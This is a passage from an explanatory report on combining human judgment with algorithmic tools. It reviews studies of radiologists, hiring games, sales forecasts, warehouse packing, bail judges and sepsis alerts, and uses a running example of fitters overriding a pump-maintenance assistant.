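| Notice and constant reminders | $20,226 |

People who saw no reminder may have had little left to learn from one, because they had only eight facts to look through and the prices they saw during training showed them when the model was wrong. Holstein and colleagues suggest that reminders might help more when there are hundreds of facts and little feedback, which is closer to conditions in a plant. The experiment also displayed the facts the model lacked, whereas in a plant, a reminder that the assistant doesn't know about swapped parts helps only if the fitter remembers the swap.

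Among the less experienced participants, those who saw only the notice at the start were slightly less accurate than those who saw no notice. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the notice lowered their trust in the model without showing them how to correct it. The estimated effect is just under twice its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance, but the explanation is plausible. A general warning that "the assistant may lack local information" gives a new fitter reason to doubt everything without explaining what to change.

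The type of heating is a fact that people might count twice. It predicts prices well on its own, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the model's other inputs already contained most of the same information. Adding the finish rating raised accuracy by about six points. Participants didn't overuse the heating type, but this was a weak test because nearly all the houses in the training phase had the same kind.

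### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether radiologists received an AI system's predictions and whether they received the patient's clinical history, which the AI system didn't have. The history improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. This is good evidence that context matters to experts, and that giving an AI tool to an expert who has context may not help.

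The original abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), attributes the missing gain to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI prediction too little weight compared with their own information, and they failed to allow for the correlation between the two. Suppose a fitter and the assistant each put the chance of a fault at 80%, when half of all such pumps have one. The combined chance is 94% if they relied on independent evidence, but still 80% if both relied on the same vibration reading, because the assistant's agreement then adds no information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds the second mistake into a theoretical model in which the benefit of an AI system depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

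Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI system, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion from an online fact-checking experiment. People responded too little to the AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information rather than because they distrusted the AI. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI prediction, although showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work.

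Dividing work by the tool's confidence makes sense when people and the tool have much the same information, but a deferral rule is better when people have facts that the tool lacks. Dividing by confidence would be a mistake at the chemical plant, because the assistant is 90% confident about every pump and might never pass one to the fitter.

### Recommendations designed around what the user knows

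A tool that people advise or overrule also needs a different design from one that decides alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 papers that compared people, algorithms and people with algorithmic help. People with help did best in only 16. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that this is partly because developers usually optimise a recommendation as if it would be carried out automatically.

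In a hiring game, 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants, some good and some bad. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60% of those for sales jobs and 40% of those for communications jobs. Someone who made perfect use of either the job or the personality type alone would be right 76% of the time. Participants could see the full distribution of applicants and an explanation of their algorithm.

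Participants received one of four algorithms or none. The predictive algorithm recommended whatever was right for most applicants of each type. The complementary algorithm did the same but left engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway. The two "triage" versions gave no recommendation for types B and C, where participants could decide well from the job alone.

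| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions | Correct with perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% | 76% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% | 84% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% | 92% |
| Triage | Reject | – | Hire | Hire | 78.8% | 92% |
| Complementary triage | Reject | – | Hire | Reject | 80.1% | 96% |

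The last column is the score of someone who made the best possible use of both the job and the recommendation.

The predictive and complementary algorithms differ only on type E. Three of the five type E applicants are good, so an algorithm that decided alone should hire all five. But two of the good applicants are engineers, whom participants already know to be good, and only one of the other three type E applicants is worth hiring. The complementary algorithm's advice to reject type E is therefore more useful to participants, although someone who always followed that algorithm would be right about 72% of applicants, compared with 76% for the predictive one.

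Participants with any of the three algorithms designed around their knowledge did significantly better than either people or the best algorithm alone. Those with the predictive algorithm only matched the best algorithm alone. The complementary triage algorithm should have been the best in theory, but it did no better than the simpler complementary one, perhaps because it was harder to understand. Of the 961 participants who had an algorithm, 376 gave a wrong answer to at least one question about how it worked, and the advantage of the better designs was clearer among the others.

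McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what participants in the game knew, which made the tool unusually easy to design. A company that sells a maintenance assistant doesn't know what a particular fitter remembers. For such cases, McLaughlin and Spiess propose a rule that learns from human mistakes rather than from outcomes alone, using records of what people decided without a tool. The tool recommends the opposite action only where those decisions went wrong often enough to justify reversing them, and otherwise gives no recommendation.

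At the plant, an inspection costs 10 and a failure costs 50, so it is worth inspecting pumps the fitter would have run if at least 20% of them would fail. A fitter who knows about the bearings runs the 900 pumps with original ones, of which about 2% fail, and inspects the 100 with sealed bearings, of which 80% would have failed. Neither group of decisions is worth reversing, so the assistant should stay silent on these alerts. If the fitter didn't know about the bearings and chose pumps to inspect at random, 90% of the inspected pumps would have been safe, and the assistant should advise running them. The rule can therefore keep the assistant from overriding what the fitter knows, even without a record of that knowledge.

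McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this rule is maximin optimal, meaning that its worst result under their assumptions is at least as good as any other rule's. One assumption is that people are at least as likely to follow advice when they would otherwise have been wrong as when they would have been right. That fails if a high confidence score persuades the fitter to run the pumps with sealed bearings. A designer who suspects this can use a variant of the rule that gives fewer recommendations. Applying the rule also requires knowing what would have happened after the decision that nobody took, which a plant's repair records often can't show.

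### Showing the facts instead of a recommendation

A tool could also pick out the facts that matter most and leave the conclusion to the user. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study this design in theory. In their model, an algorithm has the full record of a case but can show a person only a few items from it. The person combines these with any private information. One advantage is that the user can check each item, which is harder with a summary or a score.

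Which items the assistant should show depends on how the person interprets the selection. Suppose it can show either a pump's temperature or its pressure, and each is normal or high. It could show the temperature when the two readings match and the pressure when they differ. A person who knows this rule, whom Guo and Spiess call sophisticated, can work out both readings from either one. A naive person takes the reading at face value and learns nothing about the other. Guo and Spiess show that a selection rule designed for sophisticated users can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones, and that finding the best such rule can be computationally infeasible. They therefore favour simpler rules that work for naive users.

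They also prove a minimax result about private information. Extra knowledge can never increase a sophisticated user's average squared error in reconstructing the full record, so the worst case for the designer is a user who knows only the items shown. A selection rule that is best for this user has the best worst-case guarantee, whatever users privately know.

This guarantee is reassuring for a designer who can't find out what fitters know, but it is modest. It limits how much the rule can harm the least informed user, but the rule may not be best for a fitter who knows about the bearing. The error it limits is also about the tool's own records, which don't contain what that fitter knows. The proof doesn't extend to naive users, the group Guo and Spiess recommend designing for.

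A simulation based on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, with no human participants, measured the error in a simulated naive buyer's estimates, scaled to 1 when the buyer saw no facts. Showing the same ten facts about every home reduced the error to 0.39, and choosing ten facts separately for each home reduced it to 0.16. Showing all 43 facts reduced it to 0.24, less than choosing ten for each home did. But the algorithm chose facts partly by how close they brought the buyer's estimate to the home's actual market value, which it already had. A tool that has to predict an unknown outcome couldn't do this, so it would probably gain less from selecting facts.

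For the pump, the most useful item to show would be the bearing type, because the advice depends on it. A fitter who reads "open bearing, from the parts list" may well remember that he fitted a sealed one. But one of the simple rules that Guo and Spiess study highlights the values that differ most from the average, so it would not highlight the bearing, which is listed as an ordinary type. A plant should instead show the recorded facts that would change the advice if they were wrong.

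### Describing blind spots in advance

A developer can also describe a tool's weaknesses before anyone uses it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested short statements of how well a model performs on particular groups of cases. Their 225 participants looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions could make people's final answers more accurate by helping them spot the model's failures and encouraging them to rely on it where it was strong.

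In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues present software that searches past cases for groups in which people should change how much they rely on the AI. A language model describes each group in words, and people learn these descriptions as rules in a short onboarding course before they start work. In tests on object detection and question answering, the method could make people and AI more accurate together.

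Both methods need past cases that software or a researcher can sort into groups. They could show that the assistant does badly on old pumps or in hot weather, but not that it does badly on pumps with sealed bearings if nobody recorded which pumps have them.

Engineers can describe this kind of gap before they have any data on outcomes, because they know the tool's inputs. On the day of installation, they can already write, "The assistant takes bearing types from the parts list and has no information about unrecorded swaps." This resembles the disclosure that helped in the demand experiment. The results on house prices suggest placing it beside the recommendation rather than only in the training course. However, that experiment lasted for only 24 houses, so it doesn't show whether a standing reminder stays effective.

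EU law will require some developers to state such limitations. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that describe their capabilities and limitations, including known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect their accuracy. High-risk uses include recruitment and safety components in critical infrastructure, so an assistant that only advises on greasing pumps probably wouldn't qualify. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

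A supplier can comply by stating that the system depends on complete maintenance records, but it can't be expected to know that one storeroom ran out of bearings two winters ago. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so a manager still has to make sure the warning reaches the fitter.

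## Field data on workers who override algorithms

Field studies of overrides in warehouses and courts use records of the tool's advice, the decision someone made and some of the consequences. These decisions affect real money or a defendant's liberty, but researchers don't know how far people should have departed from the advice. In an experiment, they can work this out because they know which fact they withheld from the model. The tools in the studies below are mostly statistical models, such as forecasting formulas and points-based risk scores, rather than language models.

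### What an override record leaves out

Suppose two fitters each receive 1,000 alerts with the usual mix of pumps, and the assistant advises running every pump. Each fitter overrides it by ordering 100 inspections. One chooses the 100 pumps he knows have sealed bearings. The other distrusts software in general and chooses 100 pumps more or less at random.

| Fitter | Inspections | Failures among inspected pumps | Failures among pumps left running | Total cost |
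|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the assistant | 0 | – | 100 of 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Knows the bearings | 100 | 0 | 20 of 900 | 2,000 |
| Distrusts software | 100 | 0 | 90 of 900 | 5,500 |

The two sets of overrides look the same in the maintenance records, because an inspection always prevents the failure. The records contain only the outcome of the action somebody took, not what would have happened otherwise, which is known as the selection problem. Comparing overridden cases with the rest doesn't solve it, because people tend to override the awkward cases, so a bad result after an override might have been worse without it.

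The fitters do differ in the failure rate of their other pumps, which was 2.2% for the one who knows the bearings and 10% for the one who distrusts software. This comparison is fair only because both inspected the same number of pumps and received the same mix.

### Changes to sales forecasts

Sales forecasts mostly avoid the selection problem, because actual sales can be compared with both the software's forecast and the planner's. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products from three manufacturers (of medicines, food and household goods) and one retailer. At each company, software forecast the next month's or week's sales from past sales, and planners, marketing staff and others could then meet and change the forecast. They changed between 61% and 92% of forecasts at the manufacturers and about 9% at the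 retailer.

The errors below are percentages of actual sales. The means leave out the most extreme 2% of cases.

| Forecasts that people changed | Mean error, software | Mean error, after the change | Median error, software | Median error, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
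| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast improved accuracy at both the retailer and the manufacturers. Raising one made the retailer's forecasts much worse. At the manufacturers, it reduced the median error but increased the mean, which suggests a few very damaging changes among many useful ones. Fildes and colleagues blame optimism, and the retailer's results support this explanation. When staff raised a forecast, sales came in below the software's original figure about half the time, whereas sales exceeded that figure only about a fifth of the time when they lowered one.

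Part of the gap may have other causes. A percentage error can't exceed 100% when a forecast is too low but has no limit when it is too high, so this measure penalises high forecasts more. A low forecast can also reduce sales, and so look more accurate, if it leads the company to stock too little. The retailer's staff also often entered the amount they wanted to stock rather than the amount they expected to sell. This may have been a sensible stocking decision, but it made their figures poor forecasts.

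The size of a change mattered too. The published version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), reports that changes improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies, and that larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. A planner who has heard about a big promotion has a reason to make a large change, but a change of a few per cent may be just tinkering. In the 2006 data, the manufacturers' larger increases were in the right direction 74% of the time, against 55% for smaller ones.

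In the 2006 version, a ban on small changes brought no reliable gain in accuracy when tested on later data. For forecasts that the manufacturers had lowered, cancelling the smaller half of the changes raised the mean error from 29.8% to 36.0%. Many of those small changes were in the right direction but didn't go far enough.

These results reflect more than local knowledge. The retailer's software was so poorly tuned that repeating the previous week's sales gave a better forecast, so some changes probably corrected a bad formula. At three of the companies, the software had a space for staff to note why they made a change, but they used it so haphazardly that they couldn't explain their past changes from the notes.

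### Store orders, car parts and boxes

Workers can be right to override a tool whose goal is too narrow. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 combinations of product and store at five branches of a supermarket chain. Software recommended how much to order, and store managers consistently changed the recommendations, partly by bringing orders forward. The researchers used regressions to find which product features predicted these changes. They concluded that managers were allowing for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that better-stocked shelves might bring, both of which the software left out.

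This design doesn't show what would have happened to each order if the manager hadn't changed it. But van Donselaar and colleagues also built a new ordering rule from the managers' behaviour and compared its performance with the managers'. The rule spread the handling work more evenly with about the same average stock. The managers therefore seem to have known something useful but applied it unevenly, and once it was built into a program, the chain no longer needed most of the overrides. This method can capture a lasting fact about a store, such as how long a case takes to unpack, but not a one-off event such as a single swapped bearing, which leaves no pattern to learn from.

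Other managers depart from ordering advice with less reason. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who repeatedly postponed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it had not recommended, and attributes both habits to behavioural biases.

An experiment can supply the missing comparison by carrying out the software's decisions in some cases and people's decisions in others. Kesavan and Kushwaha did this at a retailer of car spare parts (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, 2020). The merchants' overrides significantly reduced profit overall, but the merchants did better than the software for products whose sales were still growing and worse for mature and declining products.

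This pattern makes sense if the merchants' advantage came from information that had not yet reached the sales data. A part for a recent car model has a short sales history, so a merchant who knows that garages are starting to ask for it has information the data lack. After ten years of sales, the data probably contain most of what he knows. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of another retailer's data, reports a similar pattern. Managers improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, and made them worse when they gave in to pressure from stakeholders.

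Warehouse workers can also depart from instructions because following them is difficult. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied the Alibaba Group's warehouses, where software tells packers which box to use and in what order to put the items in. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sun and colleagues distinguish information deviations, in which the packer knows more than the software and has a better solution, from complexity deviations, in which the packer can't or won't carry out an intricate packing plan. According to Imdahl's slides on the study, about three-quarters of box switches were to a larger box, and switching was associated with a 50% increase in packing time.

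That 50% doesn't show how much time switching boxes adds, because overrides cluster in hard cases. A package that is hard to fit into the prescribed box would probably take longer whatever the packer did.

In the second part of the study, Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and had the software change its instructions for those packages in advance. They assigned orders at random to the old or the new software. Among the targeted packages, switches to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The fall in switching is partly automatic, since a packer has less reason to ask for a larger box if the software has already offered one. The time saved is better evidence that the new instructions helped the packers as a group, because random assignment makes the two groups of packages comparable. But it doesn't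 separate the packers who had better information from those who found the plan too fiddly.

### Bail judges

The largest difference between good and bad overrides appears in data from a US court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A points system based on factors such as age and previous arrests scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

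The selection problem is severe here, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new offence outside. Without some way to fill in those outcomes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range in four steps:

1. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so every judge faced a similar mix of defendants.
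2. Some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of 14.7% misconduct if judges had released everybody.
3. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score, which gave the misconduct rate that the algorithm would produce at any release rate. If judges released everyone that the algorithm recommended releasing, for instance, the estimate was 13.8%.
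4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

In symbols, the effect of judge j's discretion is

ΔM_j = M_j − M_algorithm(R_j)

where R_j is the share of defendants the judge releases, M_j is the misconduct rate among them, and M_algorithm(R_j) is the rate if the algorithm had chosen the same share. A positive value means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm. Holding the release rate fixed matters because a judge who is simply more lenient than the algorithm hasn't made a mistake in predicting who will offend. The comparison of the two fitters works in the same way. The assistant gives every pump the same score, so if it had to choose 900 pumps to leave running, about 10% of them would fail. For the fitter who knows the bearings, ΔM is 2.2% − 10%, or about −8 points, and for the one who distrusts software it is zero.

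About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release (standard error 14 points). Results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests, only missed court dates or only violent offences, so judges' preference for preventing one kind of misconduct probably doesn't explain the results. The method depends on extending the trend correctly. A more flexible curve put the misconduct rate under universal release at 13.5% instead of 14.7%, but the comparison between judges and the algorithm hardly changed.

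Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group to find out why some did better. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the factors in its score in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used the rest of the file. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither is a good indicator of risk. They were also more likely to release people whose file listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which does predict misconduct.

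The weaker judges were also influenced by unrelated cases. After a hearing for a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

The judges' results don't justify expecting 90% of fitters to do worse than a maintenance assistant. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which seldom lasted five minutes, so most of their additional information was a few more lines on the same page. A fitter who has taken the pump apart knows much more than that. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, also warns that 62 judges is a small sample for learning what the better ones do.

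Judges may also follow or override a recommendation for reasons that have nothing to do with information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compares bail cases with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because a judge who follows it is easier to defend if the defendant offends again. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) finds that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A low override rate can therefore mean that people agree with a tool or that they don't want to be blamed for ignoring it.

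Another way to deal with selection is to randomise whether a judge sees the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first such trial of a pretrial risk score. Its preliminary results suggest that the tool's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. Such a trial measures the effect of giving judges the tool, which a court needs to know before buying it, but it doesn't by itself show which overrides were sound.

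### Call workers who could check the record

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which ones to pass on for investigation. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs about families' past contact with the child welfare system, so it showed the wrong score for some calls. The researchers could compare the displayed scores with the correct ones to identify cases where the tool was wrong, without waiting to see what happened to the child.

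The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could still see the family's correct history in the agency's data system, so they could notice when a low score didn't match it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds in its summary of the study that workers used experience and outside information to forward calls with low scores.

This evidence is encouraging because the workers were handling real allegations, and people might behave differently with invented ones. But the standard of comparison was the score the software should have shown, which can also be wrong about a family. The workers also had a database open that contained the missing information, whereas no database records the swapped bearing.

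### Which overrides are worth making

These studies suggest that an override is most likely to help when it is based on a specific, recent fact that somebody else could check, such as a family's correct history or demand for a new car part. Overrides do more harm when they come from habit, optimism or general distrust. Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. The overall pattern is an inference from several settings, since none of these studies had workers write down the fact behind each override before the outcome was known.

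But a fact can be specific, recent and checkable and still be a bad reason to override. An out-of-state address is easy to check, and another defendant's violent arrest was recent and real. The weaker judges went wrong because these facts had little relevance to the defendant in front of them. Meehl's broken leg was a good reason to ignore the table because it changed the odds for that person on that night. A fitter can therefore ask how often pumps with this feature fail, compared with pumps that have the same readings but lack it. He may not know the exact figure, but "sealed bearings can't take grease" gives him a reason to expect a large difference, unlike "I've never liked this pump".

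An organisation can also find out whose overrides to trust. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in one half predicted performance in the other, with a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise. Years of experience and a law degree did not predict performance. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but past performance was much more informative than background. Most workplaces would struggle to collect enough data for this comparison, which needed at least 100 cases per judge in each half. It also needed effectively random assignment, and few plants assign alerts to fitters at random.

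### Enforcement, and overrides that leave no trace

A company whose managers often override its software may stop allowing them to. In July 2026, Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* summarised a Business Insider report based on Amazon's internal documents and messages. The software recommends where to move workers as order volume changes. Managers repeatedly overrode, disabled or avoided it, and complained that it missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns. Amazon concluded that recommendations alone wouldn't change managers' behaviour and planned to have the software enforce its recommendations. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that some managers asked their superiors to switch the staffing controls off.

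Neither account compares results on shifts where managers followed the software with those on similar shifts where they didn't, so either the managers or Amazon may be right. If the software does overreact to short slowdowns, enforcing its recommendations would remove the only check on it. Amazon could find out by first enforcing them on a random selection of shifts.

Neither account describes Amazon's software as a language model. The maintenance agent that O'Donncha and colleagues described does use one, but they didn't report how often practitioners who overrode it turned out to be right.

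Overrides of language models will also be harder to count. When a packer ignores a prescribed box, the override is easy to see in the data. But a fitter who disagrees with a chatbot can type "that bearing is sealed", and if the assistant then changes its advice to an inspection and he orders one, he will appear in the log to have followed the advice. To learn from the correction, the plant would have to save the assistant's first answer, the fitter's reply and the final answer.

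## Field trials and validation at new sites

A plant can learn from its own corrections only after using a tool for a while. Before that, it has to decide whether to trust a tool developed elsewhere. An external validation tests a tool on data from a site that had no part in building it. A field trial measures whether people do better work with the tool than without it.

### A sepsis alarm at a new hospital

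Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment can save lives, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it to alert staff when the score is high.

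Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how well it ranked patients by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The hospital's alert threshold was within the range that Epic suggested, and gave these results:

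- Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%).
- The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%).
- It caught 843 of the sepsis cases (33%) and missed the other 1,709.
- Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

Staff would therefore have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and they were already treating many of the patients who had it. Only 183 of the sepsis patients the model flagged had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. This ratio matters more to a doctor than the AUC, because an alert about a patient who is already on antibiotics adds little.

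The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably came partly from different definitions of sepsis, not only from the move to a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, although hospitals and departments bill differently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and they sometimes miss it. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. To separate the effect of the definition from that of the new site, the researchers would have had to report results at Michigan under both definitions.

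Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the original model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in one network, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill.

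In a study published in 2020, Beede and colleagues found that Google's system for screening the eyes of people with diabetes met more practical obstacles in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' retinas, and the system looked for damage that can lead to blindness. It declined to assess poor photographs, which is the kind of abstention that Phillips and colleagues recommend. But some clinics had no room dark enough to take good ones, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images. Slow internet connections delayed results. Patients with rejected photographs could face a long journey to see a specialist. Abstaining protected them from a wrong answer, but the developers could not have learned from a test on good photographs how often a clinic would get no answer, or how much of a burden a referral would be for the patient.

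### Retuning the alarm with local data

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patient records. Fine-tuning goes further than recalibration because it can change the ranking of patients as well as their scores. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had all fine-tuned the model first. In the table, each health system's alert threshold is the score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases.

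| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the original at every site; the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. This is the best recent evidence here on local tuning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its method. No site tested the new version without fine-tuning, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how well it would have performed.

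Fine-tuning did not remove the need for a local threshold. A score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. The share of alerts that are right also depends on how common sepsis is. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, s the share of those who trigger an alert, and f the share of other patients who do,

share of alerts that are right = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

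At Michigan, 4.1% of patients had sepsis. The model flagged 60% of them and 17% of the other patients, so 13% of its alerts were right. If it flagged the same shares of both groups in a hospital where 1.8% of patients had sepsis, only 6% of its alerts would be right. MetroHealth has that lower rate of sepsis, but 20% of its alerts were right because the model flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital, which was more common at MetroHealth and Emory.

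The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there. How quickly a laboratory returns a blood count depends on local conditions, as does the lighting in a Thai clinic.

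Even with the better model, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would cut the number considerably without making them more accurate. The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

Recalibration can save a lot of money even when it adds no new facts about individual cases. At the second chemical plant, where 40% of the bearings are sealed, following the assistant's advice to run every pump costs about 16,700 per 1,000 alerts. Once engineers have collected some local outcomes, they can lower the assistant's score from 90% to 67%, which makes inspecting every pump the better choice, at a cost of 10,000. If the plant also knew which bearings were sealed, it could inspect only those pumps and spend about 4,700. Recalibration alone would therefore achieve a little over half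 of the possible saving.

### Learning from other agents' chats

A tool has a better chance of learning local practice in customer support, because much of the work leaves a written record. A model trained on past chats and their outcomes can learn which questions and replies tend to solve a customer's problem. These may include habits that good agents follow but cannot explain.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used data from 5,172 support agents to measure the effect of an AI assistant as it was gradually introduced. The assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The 2023 version reported an average gain of 14%, and 34% for novice and low-skilled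 agents.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the assistant passed on the methods of the best agents. An early abstract of *Generative AI at Work* calls these methods "potentially tacit knowledge" and describes the evidence as suggestive. The argument fits the pattern of gains, since the agents with the most to learn from good agents improved most. But the pattern is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the assistant supplied clear writing and general troubleshooting advice that experienced agents didn't need. A company could test which explanation is right by giving some agents an assistant trained on its own chats and others a general model that wasn't trained on them.

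If the argument is right, some tacit knowledge can enter a database. A customer service agent may not be able to say how she calms an angry customer, but her messages show what she did, and the customer's replies show whether it worked. An experienced worker who judges a pump by touching the casing leaves no such record unless somebody writes down what he felt and what happened to the pump.

A newer trial at the Chinese company Alibaba randomly assigned access to an AI assistant, so differences between the agents are less likely to explain its results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that agents with the assistant identified customers' problems sooner, finished chats faster and received better ratings. This strengthens the case that such assistants help in customer service, but the better ratings could come from polished writing as easily as from local methods.

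The slight fall in quality among the best agents is a warning for organisations whose experts know more than the records contain. A tool that learns from past work can bring a novice closer to good existing practice, but it is less useful to the experts who set that standard. These experts may also accept a suggestion that is worse than what they would have written.

### A safety net for clinics in Nairobi

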